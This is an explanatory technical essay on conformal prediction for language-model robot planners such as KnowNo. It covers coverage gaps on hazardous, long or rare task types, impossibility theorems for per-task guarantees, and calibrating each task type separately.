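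For the invented planner, no set is empty, and the robot acts without asking for help on 92.05 percent of tasks. When it does, it is wrong 10.8 percent of the time (9.90/92.05). This error rate is 7.6 percent (7/92) on routine tasks but 70 percent (65/93) on hazardous tasks, so if the robot starts a hazardous task without asking for help, it is probably doing the wrong thing.

With more options, as in KnowNo, whether a miss is silent depends on how the planner spreads its confidence over the wrong options. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and the correct option has a confidence of 0.10. If one wrong option has 0.85, the robot carries it out and the error is silent. If two have 0.44 and 0.43, the person sees both and can halt the robot. If three have 0.30 each, the set is empty and the robot stops for help. A type with 35 percent coverage could therefore have silent errors in anywhere from none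 to 65 percent of its tasks. The marginal guarantee limits silent errors only by limiting misses, so it allows them in up to α/p of the tasks in a type with share p.

A halt also depends on the person giving faithful help, which KnowNo assumes. Someone in a hurry might instead pick the less bad of two wrong options, and the robot would then carry it out.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how many confident errors a prediction set catches when three language models debate multiple-choice exam questions, most with ten possible answers. The system combines the models' stated probabilities, builds a prediction set from the result, and, like KnowNo, acts only if the set holds a single answer.

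In 586 cases, the models unanimously agreed on a wrong answer at the end of the debate. With a 95 percent coverage target, the prediction set held several answers or none in 81.9 percent of these cases, so a person would have reviewed them. In the other 106 or so, the set held a single answer and the system would have acted on it. The paper stresses that the coverage guarantee does not ensure this rate of review, and that a single answer in the set may still be wrong. Simple cutoffs on the top probability or on the spread of probabilities caught a similar share of the errors.

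The share of errors caught also depends on the models' confidence in wrong options. The invented planner gives the wrong option the higher confidence on 72 percent of hazardous tasks. On 7 percent of hazardous tasks, that confidence is only 0.60, so both options stay in the prediction set and the robot asks for help. On another 65 percent, it is at least 0.90 and the robot acts on the wrong option.

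### Long tasks

A type of task can have low coverage even if none of its steps is unusually hard, because planners such as KnowNo and CoFineLLM score a whole task by its worst step. A task with fifteen steps has more chances to include a bad step than a task with three.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model in which a language model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is that probability raised to the power t. The same formula shows how coverage can fall on longer tasks. Suppose that at the chosen threshold, each step's prediction set contains the correct action 98 percent of the time, independently of the other steps. Then the sets contain every correct action in about 94 percent of three-step tasks (0.98³), but in only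 about 74 percent of fifteen-step tasks (0.98¹⁵).

If 80 percent of tasks have three steps and 20 percent have fifteen, average coverage is 0.80 × 94.1 + 0.20 × 73.9 = 90.1 percent. The planner meets a 90 percent target even though more than a quarter of the long tasks fail. To reach 90 percent on the long tasks alone, it would need 99.3 percent coverage at each step, compared with 96.5 percent for the short tasks.

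Current planners could have low coverage on a rare type of task. In CoFineLLM, Wang and colleagues let the number of steps vary between missions and compute one threshold for all of them, so the guarantee holds on average over short and long missions.

Real steps are not independent, so coverage of long tasks could be higher or lower than it would be if they were. It is higher if the misses cluster in a few tasks that are hard throughout. In the extreme case, 2 percent of tasks have a miss at every step and the rest have none, so coverage is 98 percent at any length. If instead no task has more than one miss, coverage of fifteen-step tasks falls to 70 percent. The true figure depends on the mix of tasks, and an engineer can find it only by testing long tasks separately.

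The chance of a miss may also grow as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues asked language models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and found that accuracy at each step fell over time. They traced part of the fall to the models' own earlier mistakes, which made new ones more likely. But even when the researchers replaced the earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy was lower at the hundredth step than at the first. In models that reason before answering, earlier mistakes did not make new ones more likely.

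For a planner that asks for help, only the second effect, the growing length of its record of the task, can lower coverage. The planner's own mistakes cannot lower it further, because the record contains only correct actions until the first miss, and after that miss the task has already failed.

Newer models also do worse on long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code that builds and runs simulated 3D worlds. On one set of its tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra, and of Fable 5.1 working through the coding tool Claude Code, were about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped much less when it worked through another coding tool, Codex CLI. These scores measure the quality of finished work and can't be converted into coverage, but they suggest that a constant 98 percent per step may be too optimistic for long tasks.

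## How large are the gaps that have been measured?

The invented planner missed 65 percent of hazardous tasks. Measuring such a gap in a real planner requires counting misses by task type, and Ren and colleagues do not report those counts for KnowNo's kitchen test. The gap cannot be measured from their simulations either, because no single threshold applied to all three kinds of ambiguous instruction they tested. They calibrated separately for instructions with vague object names, numbers and positions.

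### KnowNo on safety-critical tasks

Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on dangerous orders alone, as a baseline for their own method, introspective planning. In that method, the language model looks up worked examples of reasoning before it rates the options. They added an oven, a deep fryer and various trays and dishes to KnowNo's kitchen. Some orders have one right answer once safety is considered, such as "Place the tray in the oven" when one tray is metal and the other plastic. Others leave several safe choices, and some are unsafe as given, such as "Put the metal bowl in the microwave." They used GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, and set a target of 85 percent.

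| KnowNo's results | Mixed tasks | Safety-critical tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains the action the person wanted (coverage) | 84.5% | 83% |
| Robot asks for help | 77.5% | 78% |
| Set contains an unsafe option | 7% | 64% |

Coverage on the dangerous orders was only 1.5 points lower than on the mixture. This difference measures the gap only if both tests used the same threshold. Liang and colleagues write that all their calibrations used the same 400 tasks, which implies a shared threshold, but they do not confirm this for the safety test. If that test's threshold was computed from dangerous orders alone, the result does not show how well a pooled threshold covers those orders.

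The test was also small. Liang and colleagues assembled 200 safety-critical scenarios, but every figure they give for this test is a whole percentage, which suggests they tested on 100 of them. With 83 successes in 100, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 90 percent.

Still, the gap could have been far larger. If the dangerous orders in the two tests were alike, they made up at most about 11 percent of the mixed test, because a larger share would have put unsafe options in more than 7 percent of its sets. In that case, a planner could miss every dangerous order and still meet an 85 percent guarantee.

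These orders were indeed hard for the language model. Liang and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting it to list the acceptable actions directly, with no calibrated threshold. Those methods succeeded on 82.5 to 88 percent of mixed tasks but only 45 to 55 percent of safety-critical ones. It is therefore realistic to assume, as the invented planner did, that a model can do much worse on hazardous tasks. KnowNo avoided the drop because its threshold was low enough to keep the right action, but the low threshold also led it to ask for help on more than three quarters of tasks. A model that handled routine tasks better would get a higher threshold, which could exclude more of the right actions on dangerous tasks.

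Introspective planning did best on the safety test when it, too, listed actions directly. That way, it succeeded on 93 percent of tasks and included an unsafe option in 6 percent of sets, but it had no coverage guarantee.

### Why good coverage can come with unsafe options

Coverage depends only on whether the set contains the right action. In the safety-critical tasks, 17 percent of KnowNo's sets lacked the right action and 64 percent contained an unsafe option. At least 47 percent (64 − 17) therefore contained both the right action and an unsafe option, and each of those counts as a success. The set with the plastic bowl and the metal bowl is an example.

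The robot asks for help in these cases. A person who sees why it is asking will pick the plastic bowl, but one who assumes that a robot would only suggest safe actions might not.

Lowering the threshold improves coverage but lets in more unsafe options. A planner that listed every option for every task would have perfect coverage but would offer the metal bowl every time.

A more direct measure of danger is how often the robot takes an unsafe action without asking. Liang and colleagues report that this happened in two of 200 tasks (1 percent) on the mixed test, but they give no figure for the safety-critical test. The rate there could be as high as 17 percent, since an unsafe action taken without asking is always a miss. On the mixed test, 35.3 percent of the actions KnowNo took without asking were overconfident or wrong, even though coverage was within half a percentage point of the target.

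### Ambiguous, unambiguous and unfamiliar orders

Liang and colleagues ran three more tests on KnowNo's original kitchen tasks, again with a target of 85 percent. KnowNo's coverage was as follows.

| Test | Number of tasks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed orders | 200 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Unambiguous orders only | 200 | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| Ambiguous orders only | 200 | 84.5% | 93.5% |
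| New scenes and instructions | 100 | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The last three rows come from tests on separately assembled tasks, so they are not a breakdown of the first row. With GPT-4 Turbo, coverage was lower on the mixed orders than on any of these three tests, which would be impossible if the first row were their average. The separately assembled tasks were evidently easier for that model.

With GPT-3.5, coverage was six points lower on ambiguous orders than on unambiguous ones. Chance alone could produce a difference that large with 200 tasks in each test. Coverage on the new scenes was lower still, but those tasks differ from the calibration tasks by design, so exchangeability fails and even the marginal guarantee does not apply. The navigation experiments of Feliren and colleagues had the same problem in unfamiliar buildings.

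These categories are also broad. The ambiguous orders include some that leave open which drawer to put a Coke in and others that leave open which bowl to heat, so coverage could still be poor for the dangerous ones even though it is 84.5 percent for ambiguous orders overall.

### Image classifiers

Researchers have measured much larger gaps outside robotics, in systems with more categories and more test data. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, audited three families of vision-language models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), which classify an image by comparing it with a short text description of each possible class. The nonconformity score in their main results differs from KnowNo's. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class to its confidence in every class it ranks higher.

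Sharma and Dutta's test on photographs of 196 kinds of car is the closest parallel to a planner in a familiar kitchen, because the calibration and test photographs came from the same collection. CLIP had 90 percent coverage overall and 18 percent on the worst kind of car. The worst of 196 results will be low partly through luck, so Sharma and Dutta simulated a classifier with exactly 90 percent coverage on every kind. In 97.5 percent of the simulations, coverage on the worst kind was 56 percent or better, so luck alone does not explain CLIP's 18 percent.

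The other two families, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, did better. They identified 88 to 91 percent of the cars correctly, compared with 64 percent for CLIP, and their coverage on the worst kind of car was 41 and 52 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the kinds fell below the simulated floor. On photographs of food, which all three families classified well, almost no category fell below it. Sharma and Dutta conclude that the gap appears where accuracy varies a lot between classes.

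The gap was wider when Sharma and Dutta calibrated on ordinary photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and tested on sketches of the same kinds. Overall coverage was about 86 percent for all three families, against a target of 90 percent. Coverage on the worst class was zero, and 10 to 12 percent of classes had coverage below 70 percent. Almost no class would fall that low if true coverage were 90 percent in every class. The marginal guarantee does not apply to this test, because photographs and sketches are not exchangeable. An engineer who saw only the overall figure might not realize how poor coverage was for some classes.

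Overall coverage stayed high because of the images that the models classified correctly. A model's set contained the correct class 97 to 99 percent of the time when its top guess was right, but 65 to 75 percent of the time when that guess was wrong. In the classes with the lowest coverage, most top guesses were wrong.

Three further results bear on what an engineer could do about such a gap:

- The calibration photographs gave little warning. Neither accuracy nor coverage on a class of photographs was much of a guide to coverage on the sketches of that class, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.19.
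- Larger models did not close the gap. The largest SigLIP model classified 73 percent of sketches correctly, up from 66 percent for the smallest, but 11 percent of classes still had less than 70 percent coverage.
- A stricter target helped little. With a target of 99.9 percent, CLIP's coverage on its worst class of sketches rose only to 31 percent, and the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 classes.

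This audit measures coverage separately for each correct answer, so the equivalent for a planner is coverage for each correct action, not for each task type. An engineer can sort tasks by hazard before the robot acts, but can sort them by correct action only after someone has supplied the answer.

### Forecasts for Alzheimer's patients

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, measured coverage gaps between groups that are known in advance, as hazards often are. They forecast the test results of people in two long-running Alzheimer's studies, using brain scans, cognitive scores and other measurements from one visit. They used conformal prediction to put a band around each forecast, and counted a forecast as covered if all the later measurements fell inside their bands. Before looking at coverage, they named the highest-risk group for each of eight attributes,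 such as age, genetic risk and severity of dementia.

One study set a 90 percent target and used a single threshold for all patients. Coverage was 90.6 percent for men and 82.5 percent for patients with the most severe dementia, but the second figure comes from only 40 visits, too few to rule out 90 percent. The averages across groups are stronger evidence of a gap. Coverage for groups at high clinical risk fell short of the target by an average of 6.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9), while demographic groups showed no average shortfall. Coverage was lowest where risks combined, falling to 64 percent among patients with severe dementia who also carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

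The paper's results show that a pooled threshold under-covered the high-risk group in 44 percent of the 68 combinations of group, forecasting model and target, or about 30 of them. A separate threshold per group did so in 71 percent. The abstract gives 57 of 68 for pooled thresholds, which the results do not support. That figure probably counts every combination in which either method fell short.

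Zhong and colleagues trace the shortfalls to two causes, one for each method. A pooled threshold gives too little coverage to groups whose forecasts have more large errors than the population's, much as it did for the invented planner's hazardous tasks. Across 90 group results, coverage was lower where this mismatch was larger, with a correlation of −0.83.

Separate thresholds fail because some groups have very few calibration patients. In a group of four, a new patient's score exceeds all four calibration scores one time in five, so even setting the threshold at the highest score gives only 80 percent coverage. Zhong and colleagues accept this lower coverage because the usual alternative, an infinitely wide band, is useless to a doctor.

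### Equal coverage with unequal errors

*From Debate to Decision* reports results in eight subjects for a system in which three language models debate exam questions. Wang and colleagues calibrated each subject separately, so their coverage figures do not show what coverage each subject would have had under a single pooled threshold. For 90 percent coverage after the last round of debate, the threshold for an answer's combined confidence was 0.87 in mathematics but only 0.016 in law. A pooled threshold would have to lie between these values, and would probably leave coverage in law well below 90 percent.

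Separate calibration brought coverage close to the target in every subject, but the share of confident errors that the system caught still varied widely. The next table covers questions on which all three models agreed by the end, with a 95 percent coverage target. The system sends a question to a person when the prediction set contains several answers.

| Subject | Coverage, all questions | Wrong unanimous answers sent to a person | Correct unanimous answers sent to a person |
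|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.5% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Economics | 93.6% | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Physics | 94.2% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 95.6% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 95.0% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Health | 95.6% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Psychology | 93.5% | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Law | 96.4% | 97.5% | 95.9% |

The results for mathematics and law differ so much because the models were much better at mathematics. They agreed on a wrong answer in 35 of 676 mathematics questions, or 5.2 percent. A 95 percent coverage target allows 5 percent misses, so the threshold could exclude the correct answer in nearly all of these cases and still meet the target. The system caught four of the 35. In law, the models agreed on a wrong answer in 29 percent of questions. To reach 95 percent coverage, the threshold had to be low enough to keep the correct answer in most of those cases, and a threshold that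 low also kept other answers on almost every question.

The same could happen to a planner that is usually right about hazardous tasks. If it were confidently wrong on 5 percent of them, a 95 percent coverage target for those tasks would not require it to ask for help with any of that 5 percent. Calibration catches many of the planner's confident errors only if the target allows a miss rate lower than the planner's own error rate.

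### How many test tasks it takes

If 5 percent of tasks are hazardous, a test on 200 random tasks will include about ten hazardous ones. If the planner's coverage on such tasks is c, the chance that it covers all ten is c¹⁰. That chance is 5 percent when c is 0.74, so covering all ten shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that coverage on hazardous tasks exceeds 74 percent.

To show that coverage exceeds a level c, the engineer needs enough tasks, n, for cⁿ to be at most 0.05, provided there are no misses. Each miss raises the number of tasks required.

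| Coverage to be shown, with 95% confidence | Tasks needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These counts apply only to hazardous tasks. If 5 percent of tasks are hazardous, an engineer who draws tasks at random would need about 580 to get 29 hazardous ones, and nearly 6,000 to get 299. Collecting hazardous tasks on purpose, as Liang and colleagues did, takes less work, but the result will carry over only if the collected tasks resemble the hazardous tasks that the robot will meet.

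A good planner can easily fail the smallest of these tests. A planner with 95 percent true coverage on hazardous tasks has only a 23 percent chance of getting through 29 of them without a miss. The engineer needs about 180 hazardous tasks, and a test that allows several misses, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that such a planner's coverage exceeds 90 percent.

Finding a large gap takes far less data than ruling one out. In a sample of ten hazardous tasks, a planner with 90 percent coverage on such tasks would miss four or more only 1.3 percent of the time, so four misses are good evidence of a problem. The invented planner, with 35 percent coverage, would miss that many 97 percent of the time. But a planner with 80 percent coverage would miss that many only 12 percent of the time, so the engineer would usually not notice that it misses twice as many hazardous tasks as intended.

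An engineer who checks many types has to allow for chance, as Sharma and Dutta did in their simulation. If a planner has exactly 90 percent coverage on each of seven types and the engineer tests 20 tasks of each, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one type will show coverage of 75 percent or less. The engineer also has to correct for the number of types when claiming success. Showing with 95 percent confidence that all seven types exceed 90 percent coverage would take 47 tasks of each type without a miss, instead of the 29 needed for a single type.

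## Why can no method guarantee coverage for every individual task?

The more task types an engineer distinguishes, the fewer examples there are of each. If every task were its own type, most types would have no examples. A guarantee for every individual task would have to hold for those types too, and Vovk proves that a method can give such a guarantee only by keeping nearly every option nearly every time.

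### Vovk's theorem

Here a task means everything the planner sees, including the wording of the order and the description or camera image of the scene. Two people who give the same order may want different bowls, so coverage for a task is still an average over what the person might want and over calibration sets.

Suppose a method promises coverage of at least 1 − α at every task, and promises it under every possible distribution of tasks and correct actions. Engineers want the second part because they don't know the distribution, and the marginal guarantee holds without that knowledge. Vovk's theorem is that under any distribution, for every option y and almost every task x that has probability zero,

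P(the prediction set for x contains y) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability here is over calibration sets. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. A task with probability zero can still occur, just as a person can have a height of 171.30482… centimetres that nobody else will ever match to every decimal place. If the planner works from camera images or weights, it is reasonable to treat every task it meets as having probability zero.

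The theorem applies to every option, including absurd ones. With five options and a 90 percent target, each option is missing from the prediction set at most 10 percent of the time, so the average set has at least 4.5 options. The robot acts alone only when four of the five are missing. Since at most 0.5 options are missing on average, this can happen at most 0.5/4 = 12.5 percent of the time. The robot must therefore ask for help at least 87.5 percent of the time, on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

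A planner can guarantee at least 90 percent coverage for every task without any calibration data. It keeps all five options a random 90 percent of the time, and only the language model's top-ranked option otherwise. But the robot then asks for help 90 percent of the time on every task, whether the order is for a Coke or for a metal bowl in the microwave. Under the theorem, that help rate can be at most 2.5 percentage points lower. Vovk uses a similar example, which returns an empty set in the remaining 10 percent of cases, to show that the 1 − α in the theorem cannot be any higher.

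Vovk adapted the theorem from a lemma by the statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. Their lemma is about numerical predictions, for which the method has to return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α.

### The proof

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a planner guarantees 90 percent coverage on every task, but on some batch of tasks it keeps the metal bowl in its prediction set only 80 percent of the time. People who give these orders nearly always want the plastic bowl, so sometimes leaving out the metal one may seem sensible. Each task in the batch has probability zero, but the batch as a whole has positive probability.

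1. Choose a smaller batch from within this one, so small that the robot's chance of meeting any task in it is one in a million. Such a batch always exists, because no single task has a positive probability that would stop us from cutting further.
2. Imagine a second world in which the same tasks come up equally often and people want the same things, except that in the small batch they always want the metal bowl.
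3. Draw 400 calibration tasks. The chance that any of them comes from the small batch is at most 400 in a million, or 0.04 percent. If none does, the calibration set is the same in both worlds.
4. The planner can therefore behave differently in the two worlds at most 0.04 percent of the time. In the second world, it keeps the metal bowl on the small batch at most 80.04 percent of the time.
5. But in the second world the metal bowl is always correct on that batch, so coverage there is at most 80.04 percent, which breaks the promise.

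The same argument rules out any figure below 90 percent, even 89.99 percent, if the small batch is rare enough. The planner must therefore keep the metal bowl at least 90 percent of the time even in the first world, where almost nobody wants it, and the same is true of every other option.

A better language model would not help, because its confidences depend only on the task and so are the same in both worlds. Knowing exactly how often each task comes up would not help either, because the two worlds differ only in what people want.

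A method that guarantees coverage for every individual task under every distribution returns uninformative sets under every distribution in which tasks don't recur, however well behaved the distribution is. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the theorem therefore rules out a method that has this guarantee and returns large sets only under strange distributions.

Their own proof is shorter. They add a small probability ε that the robot meets one particular task with one particular correct action, rather than changing what people want on a batch of tasks. This pair appears among n calibration tasks with probability at most nε, so the method must include that action with probability at least 1 − α − nε under the original distribution. Letting ε shrink to zero proves the theorem for every task, rather than almost every task.

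### The same result from hypothesis testing

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a third proof, which treats a prediction set as the result of a statistical test on each option. The planner removes any option that fails. Coverage then means that the planner removes the correct action at most a fraction α of the time, and a small set means that it often removes wrong ones.

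A test can rarely reject a right option and often reject a wrong one only if the data look different in the two cases. Tibshirani and colleagues use a theorem that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. It limits how often a test can reject a false hypothesis to α, the allowed rate of rejecting a true one, plus a measure of how far the data under the two hypotheses differ. For a task that never recurs, that difference is zero, because the calibration set looks the same whether people who face the task want something definite or choose among the five options at random. The planner can therefore exclude a randomly chosen option at most 10 percent of the time, and the average set again has at least 4.5 options.

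On this view, the obstacle is a lack of evidence. No calibration example gives information about the exact task at hand unless the engineer assumes some connection between different tasks, and the guarantee must hold without such assumptions.

### Text prompts can repeat

One objection is that Vovk's theorem does not apply to planners such as KnowNo, which receive their tasks as text. Text prompts are countable, since one could list them by length and then alphabetically, and their probabilities add up to 1. Every prompt the robot will ever meet can therefore have a positive probability, whereas the theorem covers only prompts with probability zero.

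Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage for every task is possible when the list of possible tasks is finite. The planner computes a separate threshold for each task, using only calibration examples of that exact task. With a 90 percent target and fewer than nine calibration examples of a prompt, the planner keeps every option, so the robot would always ask for help.

A prompt that makes up 5 percent of a robot's work would appear about 20 times among 400 calibration tasks, which is enough. Most prompts are probably much rarer. Suppose a scene description lists five of 30 household objects, and the instruction is one of 20. That already makes 2,850,120 different prompts. If they were equally common, the engineer would need about 26 million calibration tasks to expect nine copies of any given prompt.

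The proof also works for a rare prompt, with a small correction. Take a prompt that has probability p, and a second world in which people who give that prompt always want option y. In the second world, the promise requires the planner to keep y with probability at least 1 − α. The calibration sets in the two worlds can differ only if the prompt is among the n calibration tasks, and the chance of that is at most np. In the first world, therefore,

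P(the prediction set for this prompt contains y) ≥ 1 − α − np.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same expression with ε in place of p. They can let ε go to zero because they introduced it themselves, but the probability of a real prompt is fixed. With five options, 400 calibration tasks and α = 0.10, the bound gives these figures.

| Probability of the prompt | Each option is in the set at least | Average set size is at least | Robot asks for help at least |
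|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 89.96% of the time | 4.50 | 87.5% of the time |
| 1 in 100,000 | 89.6% | 4.48 | 87.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 4.30 | 82.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2.50 | 37.5% |

The bound is uninformative for prompts more common than about 1 in 444. The prompts in the household example are rarer than any in the table, so the countability of text makes almost no difference for them.

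Some prompts are more common than others, but the engineer can average over all tasks. If a planner guarantees coverage of 1 − α for every prompt, each option is in the set with an average probability of at least u − α, where u is the chance that a new task's prompt does not appear in the calibration set. The engineer can estimate u as the share of calibration tasks whose prompt occurs only once. If that share is 95 percent, a planner that guaranteed 90 percent coverage for every prompt would keep at least 4.25 of five options on average and ask for help on at least 81 percent of tasks.

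Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied a related problem: how precisely one can estimate the average outcome for a given input from n data points, such as the probability that option A is correct for a given prompt. The answer depends on how often inputs recur. If there are many more than n² equally common inputs, hardly any input occurs twice in the data, and the problem is as hard as if none could recur. With far fewer than n² inputs, the estimate can become precise as n grows, even when most inputs never appear in the data.

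For 400 calibration tasks, n² is 160,000, so the household example is well into the hard range. Coverage for every prompt becomes hard sooner, once there are many more than n prompts, because only repeats of a particular prompt help with coverage at that prompt. Lee and Barber require their intervals to be right only on average over inputs, so a repeat of any input helps.

### Coverage for every large enough group

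Since single tasks are too rare to learn about, a weaker guarantee might cover groups of tasks instead. Barber and colleagues consider guaranteeing coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all tasks. This δ is unrelated to the one in KnowNo's guarantee, which stood for the share of unlucky calibration sets. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee would apply to hazardous orders, evening orders, orders that mention a bowl, and any other group that makes up at least 5 percent of tasks, even if nobody had thought of that group.

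Raising marginal coverage to 1 − αδ is enough to meet this guarantee. Misses then make up at most a share αδ of all tasks, and so do the misses within any one group. Dividing by the group's share, which is at least δ, gives a miss rate within the group of at most αδ/δ = α. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the required marginal coverage is 99.5 percent, the target that made the invented planner ask for help on every task.

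Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better than this solution, even though it does not account for which tasks are difficult.

Their theorem concerns predictions of a number, where the set is an interval and its length measures how informative it is. Let L(1 − a) be the shortest average length that gives marginal coverage of 1 − a, for a statistician who knows the true distribution. If no exact task recurs, any method that keeps the promise for every group has an average length of at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

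(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

With c = 1, this is L(1 − αδ), the shortest length the blunt solution can achieve. Smaller values of c describe a variation that builds even longer intervals and then replaces some at random with an empty set. At c = 0, the method returns either everything or nothing. The theorem therefore implies that no method can do better than the best of these crude options would do with full knowledge of the distribution.

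Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution around the forecast, with the same spread for every task. An interval with 90 percent marginal coverage is 3.29 standard deviations long. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the smallest value in the theorem occurs at c = 1, so the interval has to be at least 5.61 standard deviations long, or 1.7 times as long. A statistician who knew the distribution would need only the shorter interval, because it already has 90 percent coverage in every group.

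A list of five options has no length in the theorem's sense, so the theorem does not apply directly to a planner like KnowNo. But the lemma behind it still applies, because its proof does not require the answer to be a number. By that lemma, a method that guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for every group of tasks also guarantees it for groups defined by both the task and the correct action, such as "orders where the person turned out to want the unlikely option".

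The promise was not stated for such groups, and the planner cannot identify them in advance, but the same two-world argument extends the promise to them. Suppose a robot gets all its tasks from a pool of a billion, each drawn from the true distribution together with its correct action. No two tasks in the pool are identical, so within the pool the task alone determines what the person wants. The tasks where the person wants the unlikely option are then an ordinary group of tasks, to which the promise applies. The planner cannot detect that its tasks come from a pool, because 401 draws from a billion tasks will almost certainly all be different.

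The planner must cover at least 90 percent of the 5 percent of tasks in which it gives the correct action the least confidence. With a large calibration set, its threshold hardly varies, and it misses the tasks with the lowest confidence in the correct action. So it can miss only the lowest tenth of that 5 percent, which is 0.5 percent of all tasks. A planner with a single threshold therefore needs 99.5 percent marginal coverage, just as in the blunt solution.

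### What a marginal guarantee still gives individual tasks

Even without further assumptions, a marginal guarantee limits how many tasks can have low coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that any method with a marginal guarantee has coverage of at least 1 − α/δ on all but a share δ of tasks. If more than that share had lower coverage, their misses alone would exceed α. At α = 0.10, coverage is at least 80 percent on at least half of all tasks, and at least 50 percent on at least four fifths of them. There is no bound for the worst tenth of tasks. Colombo notes that the result is compatible with Vovk's theorem because it becomes uninformative as the share of tasks it covers approaches 100 percent. The result also doesn't identify which tasks have low coverage, which a user worried about fires would want to know.

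Colombo gets a tighter bound by using the variance of coverage from task to task. On four public datasets with a 95 percent target, the estimated variance was between 0.007 and 0.015. If the true variance were 0.01, coverage would be at least 51 percent on 95 percent of tasks, where the simple bound gives zero. But the variance is hard to establish. Under Colombo's theorem, an engineer can use an estimate only if the error in estimating coverage has a known limit at every task, which is a strong assumption. The theorem also adds an allowance for sampling error, which for 1,000 evaluation tasks and 95 percent confidence is about 0.13, or thirteen times the variance in this example. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would take about 166,000 tasks.

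Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, accept both impossibility results. They treat the miss rate as a function of the task and limit its root mean square instead of its average. Squaring gives extra weight to high miss rates. The invented planner missed 7 percent of routine tasks and 65 percent of hazardous ones. Weighting these rates by how common the tasks are gives an average of 9.9 percent, which meets a 10 percent limit, and a root mean square of 16 percent, which exceeds it.

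If the root mean square miss rate were limited to 10 percent, a task type that makes up 5 percent of tasks could have a miss rate of at most 0.10/√0.05, or about 45 percent. The marginal guarantee would allow 100 percent. However, to make the target attainable, Lee and Ren apply the limit to a smoothed miss rate, for example one that averages each task with similar tasks. The 45 percent limit would hold for hazardous tasks only if the smoothing did not mix them with routine ones.

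### Assumptions that make coverage for every task possible

The impossibility results assume that the coverage guarantee must hold under every distribution. If engineers are willing to rule out some distributions, these may include the second one in the proof, which would then no longer apply.

Tibshirani and colleagues point to the most familiar case, the textbook prediction interval from linear regression. It assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus normally distributed noise with the same spread everywhere. Under that assumption, the interval has exactly the promised coverage at every input, including new ones. The same few unknown parameters apply to all the data, so each example is informative about every other, and changing the outcomes in just one small region would violate the model's assumptions.

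The closest equivalent for a planner is to assume that the language model's confidences are the true probabilities. The planner could then guarantee at least 90 percent coverage on every task by adding options in order of confidence until their total reached 90 percent. With 0.48 for the metal bowl and 0.37 for the plastic one, the total is only 0.85, so it would keep both and add at least one more. But an engineer can't verify the assumption task by task. Lee and Barber's result implies that when prompts hardly ever recur, no amount of data can determine the probability that an option is correct for a given prompt without further assumptions.

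A weaker assumption, smoothness, is that people want similar things in similar tasks. Calibration examples close to the new task then provide information about it. Whether this is plausible in a kitchen depends on what counts as similar. "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "place the metal bowl in the microwave" differ by one word, but the second should make the robot stop. A similarity measure based on wording would treat them as neighbours, and would mislead the planner most where a small change in the scene creates the hazard.

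Under a smoothness assumption, coverage at each task can approach the target as the calibration set grows, a property called asymptotic conditional coverage. The usual method calibrates on examples within a certain distance of the new task. It shrinks that distance as data accumulate, but slowly enough that the number of examples within it keeps growing. Vovk points out that the theorem does not rule out such methods, and that Lei and Wasserman built one for numerical outcomes.

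An engineer cannot use a guarantee in the limit to work out how good coverage is with 400 examples without also knowing how quickly people's wishes can change from one task to the next. Lee and Barber cite earlier work on the related problem of estimating averages, where intervals can shrink at the best possible rate if the degree of smoothness is known, but cannot adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness.

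With unlimited data, text prompts need no smoothness assumption, because any prompt with positive probability will eventually appear nine times. With any finite amount of data, though, some rarer prompts may not have appeared yet, and the robot still has to ask for help with those.

Engineers cannot guarantee coverage for every task and every group with a calibration set of ordinary size unless they make assumptions about what people want. They can instead guarantee coverage for each of a few task types named in advance, if each type is common enough to supply its own calibration examples.

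## How does calibrating each task type separately work?

To get 90 percent coverage on hazardous tasks, an engineer can compute a threshold from hazardous tasks alone and use it only for them. This is called Mondrian calibration.

1. Before looking at any calibration scores, the engineer fixes a list of categories and a rule that puts every task in exactly one of them.
2. For each category g, the engineer computes a threshold in the usual way, but only from that category's n_g calibration tasks, so the rank is k_g = ⌈(n_g + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
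3. When a new task arrives, the planner works out its category and keeps every option that meets that category's threshold.

Calibrating each task type separately leaves the language model and its confidences unchanged. It gives group-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every category on the list.

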